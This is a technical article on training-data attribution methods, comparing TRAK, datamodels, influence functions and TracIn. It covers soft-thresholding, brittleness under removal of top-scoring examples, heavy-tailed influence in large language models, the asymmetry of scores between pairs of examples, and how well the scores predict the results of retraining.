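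Statisticians use soft-thresholding to remove noise from signals they know are sparse. Noise matters in attribution because each prediction adds up thousands of scores. Suppose 1,000 of 50,000 photographs have real effects, and every score has a random error of about 0.001. These errors make the predicted output vary by about 0.11 from one random half of the training set to another. If thresholding removed exactly the 49,000 scores that reflect no real effect, the variation due to errors would fall to about 0.016. But soft-thresholding also shrinks the estimates of real effects and removes some of the small ones.

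Park and colleagues added this step because results from datamodels had suggested that each test photograph depends on only a few training photographs. The step improved the LDS on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but not on CIFAR-2 or QNLI, which have only two classes. Park and colleagues suggest that an output depends on fewer training examples when there are more classes. This is plausible, since every photograph in CIFAR-2 shows either the same animal as the test photograph or the one the network might mistake it for, whereas most ImageNet photographs have little to do with any particular test photograph.

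For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, TRAK kept a fixed number of scores for each test example, adjusting the threshold to match. On CIFAR-10, it chose this number by cross-validation, using the models already in the ensemble when there were at least 20. On ImageNet, it kept 1,000 scores because each class has about 1,300 training photographs.

### How much of the sparsity is real?

On ImageNet, the number of nonzero scores for each test photograph is set to 1,000, so it is not evidence that a prediction depends on 1,000 training photographs. The number would be the same if the prediction depended on ten or 10,000.

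Datamodels provide better evidence, but they also have sparsity built in, because their regression penalises the total size of the weights. For each test photograph, Ilyas and colleagues tried 100 penalty strengths and chose the one that best predicted the outputs of networks held out from the regression. Without the penalty, a regression on 300,000 networks predicted new outputs worse than a regression on 10,000 networks with the best penalty. This suggests that sparse weights are a good description, but does not prove that the missing effects are zero. With 50,000 weights to estimate, shrinking the noisy ones can improve predictions even if every training photograph has a small real effect.

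The number of photographs that receive weight also depends on the size of the random subsets. Suppose the test photograph shows a plane against a blue sky, and the training set has hundreds of similar photographs. A subset with most of the data always contains plenty of them, so the output hardly varies and none of them gets much weight. In subsets with only 10 percent of the data, the number of such photographs varies enough to affect the output, and the regression spreads weight across the whole group. When the output for an unusual photograph depends on three or four training examples, large subsets make those examples easier to isolate. Ilyas and colleagues therefore fitted datamodels at several subset sizes, and in some cases the photographs with the most weight changed with the size.

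For each test photograph, they also removed between 20 and 2,560 randomly chosen training photographs with zero weight, then retrained. The margin barely changed, even when they removed 5 percent of the training set, so those photographs had no large effect as a group. But many small effects in both directions would mostly cancel in a random selection, so the experiment cannot show whether each photograph's effect is zero or just very small.

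An effect of exactly zero would be surprising, because every training photograph changes parameters that all predictions share. It is safer to interpret an estimate of zero as an effect too small for the method to distinguish from noise.

### Removing the examples at the top

Testing for brittleness doesn't require any assumptions about the attribution scores. If removing a small set of examples and retraining the model changes the prediction, then that set mattered, regardless of how it was chosen.

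Ilyas and colleagues did this for 300 random test photographs from CIFAR-10. For each one they removed the 10 training photographs with the highest datamodel weights, then the top 20, 40 and so on up to 1,280. Each time, they trained 20 networks on the remaining photographs and averaged the margins. From these averages they estimated how many photographs they would have to remove to bring the margin to zero. When they removed that many, only 67 percent of the test photographs were misclassified, so they increased every estimate by a fifth, which raised the figure to 92 percent.

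By these estimates, a fifth of the predictions can each be flipped by removing fewer than 40 chosen photographs, or 0.08 percent of the training set. About half can be flipped by removing 200 to 250 (the paper gives both figures), which is at most half a percent. These are upper limits, since removing a smaller group that the datamodel missed might also work. The best of the other methods tested, which included influence functions, TracIn and distance in the network's last layer, needed more than 600 removals to flip a fifth of the predictions.

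Flipping a prediction takes even fewer photographs if they are relabelled instead of removed. When Ilyas and colleagues gave the top training photographs the label of the most likely wrong class, 35 were enough to flip half of the predictions. Fewer are needed because relabelling a photograph pushes the network toward the wrong answer, while removing it only takes away support for the right one.

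Random removal does far less damage. Networks trained on a random half of CIFAR-10 still classified 89.6 percent of the test photographs correctly, compared with 93 percent for networks trained on all of it. This contrast could arise even if no small group of photographs had far larger effects than the rest. Suppose the 50,000 effects on one prediction come from a bell curve centred on zero. Removing the 250 most helpful photographs would then change the output more than six times as much as removing a random half typically does, because the 250 all push in the same direction, while the effects in a random half mostly cancel. Brittleness therefore shows that small sets can be decisive, but it is weak evidence that the individual effects are very unequal.

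Some of the concentration in CIFAR-10 arises because some test photographs show the same scene as training photographs. Ilyas and colleagues showed annotators each test photograph alongside the ten training photographs with the largest datamodel weights. For about 10 percent of the test photographs, most of the annotators agreed that at least one of the ten came from the same scene. Many of these pairs were nearly identical. A network can classify such a test photograph largely by memorizing the matching training photograph, so a few training photographs should have an unusually large effect.

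Park and colleagues repeated the brittleness experiment with TRAK scores instead of datamodel weights. Using an ensemble of 100 networks, they found sets of training examples whose removal was about as effective as removing the sets chosen with datamodels fitted on 50,000 networks.

They then tried removal on CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions. CLIP turns each image and each caption into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and training makes the embeddings of a matching pair more similar than those of mismatched pairs. This amounts to two classification problems, finding the right caption for an image and the right image for a caption, among the pairs in a training batch. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of the correct matches, the output function is the sum of the two margins:

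$$f = \log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} + \log\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}.$$

Park and colleagues trained CLIP models on MS COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and chose 100 image-caption pairs from its validation set. For each pair, they removed the 400 training examples with the highest scores (less than 0.5 percent of the data) and retrained the model ten times. They then measured how much the similarity between the image and its caption fell.

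| How the 400 examples were chosen | Average fall in similarity |
|---|---|
| Highest TRAK scores | 0.36 |
| Nearest neighbours in CLIP's embeddings | 0.11 |
| Highest TracIn scores | no significant change |

The 0.36 is measured relative to the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of similarity across the dataset, so it is about a third of the range that covers most pairs. That is a large change from so little data, but much of the association remains, presumably because the model can learn most of what it needs to match the pair from the remaining 99.5 percent.

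The training examples that matter most can look less relevant than examples that matter less. One caption contained the phrase "a couple of animals" and described a photograph of giraffes. The nearest neighbours all showed giraffes. The examples with the highest TRAK scores had the same phrase in their captions but did not always show giraffes, perhaps because the original caption never mentions them. For another image-caption pair, the nearest neighbour, a polar bear, had a negative TRAK score. Removing the nearest neighbours had less than a third of the effect of removing the examples with the highest TRAK scores, although someone judging by eye might prefer the nearest neighbours.

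### Heavy tails in language models

Measuring how unequal the effects are requires the whole distribution of scores. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) examined this distribution for language models with up to 52 billion parameters. It used influence functions with EK-FAC, an approximation that makes it practical to invert the curvature matrix of a very large network. Each query was a prompt and a completion, such as a message telling a chatbot that its users were about to shut it down and the chatbot's reply. Each 512-token training sequence received a score estimating how much the completion's log-probability would rise if the training set contained one more copy of that sequence.

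For each query, they scored about 5 million sequences and fitted several standard distributions to the top 500 scores. A power law fitted best for most queries. In a power law, the chance that a score exceeds $x$ is proportional to $x^{-a}$ for some exponent $a$. If $a$ is 2, doubling $x$ divides that chance by 4, no matter how large $x$ is. Under a bell curve, going from four standard deviations to eight divides the chance by about 50 billion. A power law therefore leads us to expect some scores far above the rest, which would be almost impossible under a bell curve.

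Grosse and colleagues report that the exponents for three queries are so low that the fitted distributions have infinite standard deviations. These exponents, between 2.1 and 2.57, imply an infinite standard deviation only if they describe the density of the scores. In the paper's formula, they describe the probability that a score exceeds $x$, which would make the standard deviation finite. Either way, the tail is much heavier than a bell curve's.

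They also calculated shares of the total positive score. For the model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1 percent of sequences held between 12 and 52 percent of that total, depending on the query, compared with about 7 percent for pure bell-curve noise. They call this measure very crude and suspect that it understates the concentration. If many sequences have small, random effects that cancel out, counting only the positive ones exaggerates their contribution to the total.

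Yet the most influential sequences did not explain much of any completion on their own. One percent of 5 million is 50,000 sequences. Among eight queries to the largest model, no sequence scored above 1, and scores above 0.1 were rare. If the effects add up, raising a completion's log-probability by 50, for example, would take 500 sequences with a score of 0.1 each. Grosse and colleagues conclude that the models learned these completions from many sequences together rather than by memorising a handful. The top ten sequences therefore show the largest individual effects, but probably only a small part of what produced the completion.

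These effects are estimates, and estimation errors can also produce extreme scores. Retraining models of this size would take too much computation, so Grosse and colleagues checked EK-FAC against a quantity that describes small changes around the trained parameters. They noticed that a sequence often looked irrelevant to the query when nearly all of its influence came from a handful of tokens. They could not tell whether such scores were errors or real effects.

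### Do large gradients explain the top scores?

Some training examples could also score highly because their gradients are long. The dot product of two gradients is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose the query example's gradient has length 1. A training example with a gradient of length 10 and a cosine of 0.05 gets a dot product of 0.5, while one with a gradient of length 1 and a cosine of 0.4 gets 0.4. The first ranks higher even though it is almost unrelated to the query. It would also have a large positive or negative score for many other queries, so a heavy tail might reflect a few long gradients rather than a close relationship between particular examples.

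Normalization removes the advantage of long gradients by dividing each gradient by its length, so the score depends only on the cosine of the angle between gradients. TrackStar, a method for language models, does this, and Sindlinger and colleagues normalized all the influence scores in their tests to keep unusually long gradients from dominating. Long gradients therefore cannot explain why most of the top sentences in their Wikipedia experiment mentioned only one of the two entities in a fact.

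Long gradients don't seem to be the main reason that dot products predict retraining badly. Park and colleagues found that TracIn performed about equally well when its dot products were replaced with cosines, which normalize the gradients. Reweighting by the inverse matrix helped far more on CIFAR-2, so the larger problem seems to be the few directions that dominate every dot product, which normalization does not remove. Both comparisons used the LDS, though, so normalization might still improve which examples rank highest. Grosse and colleagues found that the sequences with the largest plain dot products had no noticeable connection to the query, while those that EK-FAC ranked highest clearly shared words with it. EK-FAC also uses an inverse matrix, so this again suggests that reweighting matters, but it does not show whether the plain dot products failed because of gradient length or direction.

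The inverse matrix also limits how much a long gradient can raise a training example's scores. The matrix of kernel scores is symmetric, so the squared scores that one example gives to all training examples, including itself, also add up to its leverage. Leverage is at most 1 and averages $k/n$ over the training set. In a single model, the typical (root-mean-square) kernel score of any one example is therefore at most $\sqrt{n/k}$ times the typical score over the whole training set. That limit is about 1.6 for the CIFAR-10 settings, 3.5 for QNLI and 9 for ImageNet. Plain dot products have no such limit. Making an example's gradient 100 times longer makes its scores 100 times larger for every query.

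TRAK then multiplies the kernel score by the loss weight, which restores some of the difference in size. A photograph with a loss weight of 0.5 gets scores 500 times as large as it would with a loss weight of 0.001, for every query. At least part of this difference reflects real effects, since including the loss weights improved the LDS on CIFAR-2.

Normalizing gradients can discard useful information. In the further training that Wei and colleagues studied, for instance, a longer gradient moves the parameters further. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on gradient length, so it is better suited to finding training examples related to a query than to predicting how much the output would change without them.

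## Why does A's score on B differ from B's score on A?

Any training photograph can also serve as the example of interest, so two training photographs, A and B, have two TRAK scores between them. A's score on B estimates how much A raised the margin of B, and B's score on A estimates the reverse. Suppose their kernel score is 0.05 and the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 for A and 0.6 for B. A's score on B is 0.05 × (1 − 0.99) = 0.0005, while B's score on A is 0.05 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.02, which is 40 times as large.

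The kernel score is the same in both directions because $(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}$ is a symmetric matrix, so the scores differ only by the ratio of the loss weights:

$$\frac{\tau_A(B)}{\tau_B(A)} = \frac{1-p_A}{1-p_B}.$$

The algorithm that Park and colleagues published scores the whole training set against itself. Its result, before thresholding, is the matrix $T = KQ$, where $K$ holds the kernel scores and $Q$ is a diagonal matrix of loss weights. Each row of $T$ belongs to an example of interest and each column to a training example. For the three training examples worked out by hand earlier, with loss weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2,

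$$K = \frac{1}{6}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -2 & -2 \\ -2 & 5 & -1 \\ -2 & -1 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad T = \begin{pmatrix} 0.133 & -0.067 & -0.067 \\ -0.133 & 0.167 & -0.033 \\ -0.133 & -0.033 & 0.167 \end{pmatrix}.$$

$K$ is symmetric, but multiplying its columns by different loss weights breaks the symmetry. The score of example 1 on example 2 is −0.133, twice the score of example 2 on example 1. Examples 2 and 3 have the same loss weight, so their scores on each other match. A classifier's loss weights are never negative, so the two scores between a pair can differ in size but not in sign.

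### Trained by loss, measured by margin

The loss weight appears only once because TRAK uses A's loss but B's margin. Training on A moves the parameters along the gradient of A's loss, which is small if the network already fits A well. TRAK then measures the effect on B's margin, whose gradient does not shrink in this way. A photograph that the network already fits well therefore has little effect on others, although others may still have a large effect on its margin.

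Suppose we measured the loss of the example of interest instead. A small rise in B's margin lowers B's loss by $1-p_B$ times as much, so the estimated effect of A on B's loss is

$$-(1-p_A)\,K_{AB}\,(1-p_B).$$

Swapping A and B leaves this unchanged. In the example above, each photograph lowers the other's loss by 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.0002. B still raises A's margin much more than A raises B's, but A's loss is already close to zero, so the increase in margin hardly lowers it.

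Influence functions and TracIn are symmetric for the same reason when they use the loss for both examples, as in the versions that Park and colleagues compared with TRAK. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) gives a symmetric score without using gradients. It varies the parameters randomly and scores two examples by the negative covariance of their losses, which is the same in either order.

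TRAK could also measure the loss, but Park and colleagues argue that the loss is too nonlinear in the parameters for a linear approximation to work well. For example, if the probability of the correct class falls from 0.99 to 0.5, the margin falls by 4.6 and the loss rises by 0.68. Extrapolating from the slope of the loss with respect to the margin at 0.99 would predict a rise of only 0.046.

We can't use the LDS to check whether the ratio between the two scores is right, because they are in different rows of $T$, and the LDS tests each row separately and is unaffected by its scale. However, removing the loss weights lowered the LDS in the CIFAR-2 ablation, which supports giving training examples different weights within a row.

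### A check against exact retraining

We can compare both directions by exact retraining on a very small regression. We fit the line $y = ax$ to the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 2), with half the squared error as the loss. The best slope is 11/14, or 0.786. Without the first point it is 10/13, or 0.769, and without the second it is 0.7.

Removing the first point therefore lowers the prediction at the second by 2 × (0.786 − 0.769) = 0.033, while removing the second lowers the prediction at the first by 0.086. The table compares these exact effects with first-order estimates, which, like TRAK, leave out the leverage denominator.

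| Fall in prediction or rise in loss | First point removed, second measured | Second point removed, first measured | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction, first-order | 0.031 | 0.061 | 2.0 |
| Prediction, exact | 0.033 | 0.086 | 2.6 |
| Loss, first-order | 0.0131 | 0.0131 | 1.0 |
| Loss, exact | 0.0147 | 0.0220 | 1.5 |

For losses other than the classifier's, Park and colleagues replace the loss weight with the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. Here that derivative is, apart from its sign, the residual (the distance from the line to the point). The residuals are 0.214 for the first point and 0.429 for the second, which explains the first-order ratio of 2. So retraining does produce the asymmetry, at least in this model, and the simplified formula understates it.

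Leverage accounts for the rest of the difference in the predictions. The first point has a leverage of 1/14 and the second has 4/14. Dividing the first-order effects by one minus the leverage of the removed point gives the exact effects.

The exact changes in loss differ for two reasons. First, correcting for leverage raises the two estimates, both from 0.0131, to 0.0141 and 0.0184. Second, the squared error curves upward, so a larger change in the prediction raises the loss by more than its slope implies. This adds 0.0005 in one direction and 0.0037 in the other. Measuring the loss on both sides therefore makes the effects equal only when the changes are small.

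### One weight for each training example

The leverage denominator, like the loss weight, depends only on the training example. Even the complete formula that Tong and colleagues analyse is therefore a symmetric kernel score multiplied by one number for each training example. In *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar study the family of scores with this form, which includes influence functions. They call the number the training example's global importance and the kernel its local importance.

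Scores of this form are provably the only ones that satisfy five conditions, two of which require some symmetry. The first is that if A has no effect on B, then B has no effect on A, provided that each affects itself. The second is that the product of the scores of A on B, B on C and C on A must equal the product for the same cycle in reverse. In the line fit, the exact effects on the predictions give 0.033 × 0.257 × (−0.214) in one direction and 0.049 × (−0.429) × 0.086 in the other. Both products are about −0.0018, even though the two effects between each pair of points differ.

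TRAK's ensemble keeps this structure because it averages the kernel scores and loss weights separately. An average of symmetric matrices is symmetric, and each training example ends up with one average loss weight. Averaging the finished scores would not preserve the simple ratio, as this invented case with two models shows:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel score between A and B | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
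| Loss weight of A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Loss weight of B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Finished score of A on B | 0.040 | 0.002 | 0.021 |
| Finished score of B on A | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.009 |

With separate averages, both scores are 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015. Averaging the finished scores makes one more than twice the other, even though the average loss weights are equal, because A's loss weight happens to be large in the model with the larger kernel score. Another pair of photographs with the same average loss weights could have a different ratio.

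Training the ensemble on random halves of the data also affects the ratio. If every network gives A a probability of 0.99, but B gets 0.99 only from the networks that trained on it and 0.6 from the rest, B's score on A is about 20 times A's score on B. If every network had trained on both photographs, the two scores would be equal.

Soft-thresholding then breaks the pattern because TRAK chooses a separate threshold for each example of interest, so one score can be zero when the other is not. Suppose A and B are ImageNet photographs that score 0.02 on each other, and TRAK keeps 1,000 scores per photograph. If more than 1,000 training examples have scores on B above 0.02 in absolute value, A's score on B becomes zero. If the threshold for A is 0.005, B's score on A becomes 0.015.

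The theorem of Tsai and colleagues doesn't specify how to weight a training example. TRAK uses the derivative of the loss at the end of training. Tsai and colleagues also tried multiplying this derivative by the learning rate and summing over all the training steps that used the example. This gives weight to photographs that the network learned from early in training, even if their loss weights have been tiny since. It can also change which of two photographs has the larger score on the other.

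They compared the two choices by removing the training examples with the most negative scores, up to 10 percent of the data, then retraining the model and measuring how much its output rose. Both choices used the plain dot product of the final gradients as the kernel.

| Dataset | Rise in output, final derivative | Rise in output, sum over training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 2.41 | 3.52 |
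| CIFAR-10 | 2.81 | 3.26 |
| Toxicity (online comments) | 1.10 | 2.08 |
| AGnews (news articles) | 1.88 | 2.56 |

The experiments used small convolutional networks on two-class versions of the datasets, and the kernel had no inverse matrix. The results still suggest that loss weights from the end of training understate the effect of some examples. If so, the ratio between A's TRAK score on B and B's score on A may be wrong even when the kernel score they share is accurate.

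### Swapping training and test examples

Training photographs have scores on a test photograph, but the test photograph has no scores on them because the network never trained on it. The reverse is only a hypothetical question about how the outputs for the training photographs would change if the test photograph were added to the training set.

Ko, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis*, propose that the answers in the two directions are correlated. Write $\mathcal{L}(S, z)$ for the loss on $z$ of a model trained on $S$. For a training example $z_i$ and a test example $z$, they compare

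$$\mathcal{L}(S, z) - \mathcal{L}(S\setminus z_i, z) \qquad\text{with}\qquad \mathcal{L}(S\cup z, z_i) - \mathcal{L}(S, z_i).$$

If A is a training example and B is a test example, A's score on B is how much training on A changes the loss on B. B's score on A is how much adding B to the training set would change the loss on A. The definitions also work for groups of examples.

Their first experiment used logistic regression, which has almost no training noise, on 900 to 1,050 images from each of three datasets. They chose the ten test images with the highest loss and, for each one, correlated the two effects across training images. The average Pearson correlations were 0.998 for MNIST, 0.994 for Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and 0.967 for CIFAR-10. The rank correlations were lower, at 0.90, 0.73 and 0.81. Ko and colleagues attribute this to the many training images with nearly equal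 effects, whose order changes easily.

For a small convolutional network, the effects of single images were too noisy to measure, so Ko and colleagues formed 30 groups of training images and gave each group a different share of wrong labels, from none to all. They then compared each group's effect on a set of correctly labelled test images with the test images' effect on the group. The Pearson correlations were 0.96, 0.98 and 0.86 on the same three datasets, and the rank correlations were 0.99, 0.99 and 0.88. With only 50 test images, the Pearson correlation on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.69.

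The group experiment is weaker evidence of symmetry than it appears from these numbers. A group with many wrong labels harms predictions on clean test images, and adding clean test images makes the model fit wrong labels less well. Both effects should therefore grow with the share of wrong labels, even if the effects between individual images are far from symmetric. The experiment with single images avoids this problem, but it covers only a simple model, small training sets and test images with unusually high loss.

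Ko and colleagues prove that influence functions and TracIn give the same estimate for A's effect on B as for B's effect on A. This follows from the symmetry of the formulas, so it does not show that real retraining is symmetric. For example, suppose we hold out the point (2, 2) and fit the line to the other two. Including (1, 1) in the fit lowers the loss at (2, 2) by 0.042, while adding (2, 2) lowers the loss at (1, 1) by 0.022, so the first effect is nearly twice the second. Ko and colleagues leave a general theory to future work.

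The hypothesis is compatible with TRAK's unequal scores, because it measures loss on both sides and predicts a correlation, not equality. In TRAK's linear model, adding the test example $z$ changes the loss of training example $i$ by about

$$-(1-p_z)\,K_{iz}\,(1-p_i) = -(1-p_z)\,\tau_i(z).$$

The factor $1-p_z$ is the same for every training example, so ranking training photographs by how much their loss would fall if we added $z$ gives the same order as ranking them by their single-model TRAK scores on $z$. If we ranked them by the change in their margins instead, the factor $1-p_i$ would disappear, leaving the order given by the kernel scores alone. Those scores predicted the results of retraining less well on CIFAR-2.

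Ko and colleagues turned the hypothesis into a method called Forward-INF. It takes a few training steps that raise the loss on the test example, then records how much the loss on each training example changes. It needs gradients only for the test example, which saves a lot of computation when the training set is large. They tested it by searching for exact copies of test photographs in the training data. On CIFAR-10, it ranked the copy first every time and took 0.3 minutes per photograph. The best influence-function setting ranked the copy first 45 percent of the time and took 15 minutes, and TracIn ranked it first at most 6 percent of the time.

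We can infer little about symmetry from this success. To first order, a small step on the test example changes each training loss in proportion to the dot product of the two examples' loss gradients, which TracIn also computes from a single checkpoint. The swap alone therefore cannot explain the large gap between the two methods, though longer steps or a different choice of layers might. Exact copies are also a special case because they have the same gradients and loss weights, so their TRAK scores on each other are equal before thresholding.

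### Scores are not similarities

Loss weights can give a training example a higher score than a more similar one, contrary to what people often expect. A near-copy with a kernel score of 0.2 and a loss weight of 0.001 gets a TRAK score of 0.0002. A loosely related photograph with a kernel score of 0.01 and a loss weight of 0.5 gets 0.005, which is 25 times as much. These scores may be fair estimates of the two examples' effects even though they rank the examples poorly by resemblance.

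Negative scores can also come from very similar examples, since the margin depends on the label. Park and colleagues show a case from QNLI. The example of interest asks about the percentage of households headed by a woman without a husband, and its passage contains census figures. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring training examples share a passage of census figures from another place. They differ in the question and in whether the passage answers it.

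Clustering or graph software usually takes one similarity per pair. If we drew an arrow from A to B whenever A's score on B exceeded some cutoff, photographs with large loss weights would have arrows to many others and look like hubs, even if their kernel scores were ordinary. Averaging the two scores does not fix this. For the pair with scores of 0.0005 and 0.02, the average is about 0.01, which mostly reflects B's loss weight.

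*The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks* (2019) bases its similarity measures for clustering on a similar quantity, which is how much a training step on one input changes the prediction for another. The size of that step depends on the derivative of the loss, which is small for an input the network already fits. Without a correction, such an input would seem dissimilar to everything.

*Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* (Charpiat, Girard and colleagues, 2021) defines a measure without using the loss. It is the change in the output for $x'$ when the parameters are adjusted just enough to raise the output for $x$ by one unit. This equals the dot product of the two gradients divided by the squared length of the gradient at $x$. The measure is also asymmetric, but because the gradients can differ in length. If their lengths are 1 and 10 and their dot product is 5, the measure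 is 5 when $x$ has the shorter gradient and 0.05 when it has the longer one.

For a symmetric similarity, they suggest the plain dot product or the cosine, which is 0.5 here. They object to using the loss because, when labels are noisy, the loss gradients that remain after training point in random directions, so a similarity built from them would partly reflect the labelling errors. *Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels* (2025) uses their dot product to measure similarity between examples.

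The equivalent for TRAK is to take the kernel scores before applying loss weights and thresholds, and divide each one by the square root of the product of the two leverages:

$$\frac{K_{ij}}{\sqrt{K_{ii}\,K_{jj}}}.$$

The result is symmetric and lies between −1 and 1. For the three small examples, it is −0.63 between the first and each of the others, and −0.20 between the second and third. It still depends on the labels, so it measures whether two labelled examples push the model in the same direction, not whether two pictures look alike.

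Clustering can also compare whole lists of scores. Park and colleagues describe $z$ by the scores of all the training examples on it, so two photographs are similar if the same training examples affected both. This also works for test photographs. Training examples with large loss weights count more in this comparison, which is reasonable if the aim is to group predictions that have the same sources.

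If we instead compare columns of $T$, we group training examples that affect the same outputs. Each loss weight multiplies a whole column, so it does not change the cosine between two columns. For a single model scored on its own training set, this cosine equals the normalized kernel score above because $K^2 = K$.

Two examples canlike be similar in how they influence a model, which is different from influencing each other, and some applications need only that similarity. *Group-Level Data Selection for Efficient Pretraining* (2025) clusters training texts by the similarity of embeddings learned so that texts in a cluster have similar influence. Influence varied less within these clusters than within clusters based on meaning.

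## How well do the scores predict what retraining does?

In 2023, Park and colleagues measured the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the rank correlation between predicted outputs and those of retrained models, on four tasks. They trained five models on each of 100 random halves of each training set and averaged the LDS over 2,000 examples of interest. The table gives each method's LDS, followed by the number of trained models it used and its running time on one A100 graphics processor.

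| Task | TRAK | TracIn | Influence functions | Datamodels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | 0.203 (5 models, 3 min) | 0.056 (100 models, 100 min) | – | 0.162 (1,000 models, 500 min) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.271 (20 models, 20 min) | 0.056 (20 models, 60 min) | 0.037 (1 model, 20,000 min) | 0.199 (5,000 models, 2,500 min) |
| QNLI | 0.416 (10 models, 640 min) | 0.077 (1 model, 284 min) | 0.114 (1 model, 18,000 min) | 0.344 (20,000 models, 176,000 min) |
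| ImageNet | 0.188 (100 models, 2,920 min) | 0.008 (1 model, 76 min) | 0.037 (20 models, over 100,000 min) | 0.145 (30,000 models, 525,000 min) |

On ImageNet, datamodels took a year to compute and had a lower LDS than TRAK, which took two days. These datamodels were far from their best, though, because they overtake TRAK when fitted with enough networks. Ilyas and colleagues used 300,000 networks for CIFAR-10, where this comparison used 5,000.

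The influence functions in the table are also a weak version. Park and colleagues computed them from the last layer only, because the algorithm diverged or ran out of memory with more layers. When TRAK with 100 models also uses only the last layer, its LDS on QNLI falls from 0.589 to 0.195, about the same as the 0.19 they report for influence functions. Much of TRAK's lead therefore came from using gradients from every layer. Later versions of influence functions, such as EK-FAC, cover most layers, so they are a harder test for TRAK.

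### What a correlation of 0.3 means

Vary and colleagues found that predicted and retrained outputs come close to following a joint normal distribution. For such pairs, an LDS of $\rho$ fixes how often the scores put two random subsets in the right order:

$$\frac12 + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\left(2\sin\frac{\pi\rho}{6}\right).$$

An LDS of 0.271 gives 59 percent, where guessing gives 50. The QNLI result gives 64 percent and the ImageNet result 56 percent.

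Some of the misordered pairs are due to noise in the retrained models. On a typical CIFAR-10 photograph, this noise would limit even perfect predictions to an LDS of about 0.77. Dividing by 0.77 raises TRAK's LDS on CIFAR-10 from 0.271 to about 0.35, which corresponds to 62 percent of pairs correctly ordered. The same correction changes almost nothing on QNLI, because fine-tuned language models vary much less with the random seed.

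The LDS also indicates how accurate the individual scores are. If each training example $i$ has a true effect $\beta_i$ and the effects add up exactly, then over random subsets of a fixed size, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between $\sum \tau_i$ and $\sum \beta_i$ equals the correlation between the scores $\tau_i$ and the effects $\beta_i$ over the training set. A noise-free LDS of 0.35 therefore means that the scores account for roughly 12 percent of the variance in the effects, which is too little to trust the score of any one photograph.

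Removing a large group of the highest-scoring examples can change a model's output substantially, as it did with CLIP, even though the same scores rank random subsets only a little better than chance. If scores and effects are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.35, the 500 highest-scoring photographs in CIFAR-10 have true effects that average about 0.93 standard deviations above the mean. Many of the 500 will have little effect or a negative one, but together they change the output by about 470 times the standard deviation of a single example's effect. Removing a random half of the data typically changes it by about 110 times that standard deviation.

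Park and colleagues also compared TRAK's scores with datamodel weights on CIFAR-10. For 1,000 examples of interest, they computed the rank correlation over the training photographs with nonzero datamodel weights. The correlation was 0.26 for TRAK with 100 models and 0.19 with 20, compared with 0.00 for TracIn and 0.03 for influence functions. TRAK and datamodels therefore agree only loosely about which photographs matter more. Part of the disagreement is noise, since datamodel weights are also estimates, and a rank correlation counts the order of two tiny weights as much as the order of two large ones.

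### Removing the sources of a fact

Park and colleagues tested TRAK on text using mT5-small, a language model with 300 million parameters, and FTRACE-TREX, a benchmark that Akyürek and colleagues built from encyclopedia abstracts, each annotated with the facts it states. They fine-tuned the model to fill in a name hidden in each abstract, as in "__ is the capital of France". TRAK's output function here is the sum of the margins for the hidden tokens. The examples of interest are queries that the model answers correctly only after fine-tuning.

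The benchmark measures how well a method picks out the abstracts that state the fact from 300 others that do not. The score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first correct abstract, so a method whose first correct abstract always ranked second would score 0.5. TRAK scored 0.42 and TracIn 0.09. BM25, a standard text-search formula that counts shared words and gives rare words more weight, scored 0.77.

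Park and colleagues then took 50 of the queries, removed abstracts from the training set of about 1.56 million, and fine-tuned eight new models for each kind of removal.

| Abstracts removed | Number | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK's top 500 for each query | 17,914 | 34% |
| BM25's top 500 for each query | 18,146 | 10% |
| All abstracts stating the facts | 10,780 | 12% |

The models still answered 88 percent of the queries when trained without any of the abstracts that stated these facts. Park and colleagues conclude that TRAK's low benchmark score is a fault of the benchmark, because finding a text that supports an answer is a different task from finding the text that caused the model to give it. They offer three explanations for why the abstracts mattered so little, but did not test them separately.

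One possible explanation is that the annotations are incomplete, so some abstracts that stated the facts stayed in the training set. Park and colleagues doubt that this explains so large a gap, and the BM25 result supports them. An abstract that states a fact usually shares rare words with the query, so BM25's top 500 should have included many of the unlabelled ones, but removing those 500 did no more damage.

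Another possibility is that the model combines facts. It could learn from one abstract that the largest pyramid is in Giza and from another that Giza is in Egypt, and so work out which country has the largest pyramid, although neither abstract counts as a source. Consistent with this, Sindlinger and colleagues found that most of the top-scoring sentences in their Wikipedia experiment mentioned only one of the two entities in a fact. They did not test whether removing those sentences had any effect.

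The remaining explanation is that models learn from the form of a sentence. "A person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian" may help a model call a person from Korea "Korean". The best evidence that form can matter this much comes from arithmetic in *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026). The study trained small language models on worked examples, code traces and verbal descriptions of the same kinds of calculation, along with isolated sums and products. Only the worked examples had the same layout as the test problems. When training continued without them, the model solved none of the 200 problems, compared with 148 when the same amount of random data was removed. It still solved 139 without the code traces and 144 without the verbal descriptions.

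The mT5 experiment also has gaps. Park and colleagues did not test the effect of removing the same number of abstracts at random. They chose queries that one fine-tuned model had answered correctly, and another run might miss a few of these even with all the data, which may partly explain the falls of 10 and 12 percent. They also removed the abstracts for all 50 queries at once, so an abstract chosen for one fact could have mattered for another. TRAK might have picked abstracts that teach the model how to answer queries in general. However, its 50 lists of 500 (25,000 entries) contained about as many distinct abstracts as BM25's, which suggests that it did not pick the same ones every time.

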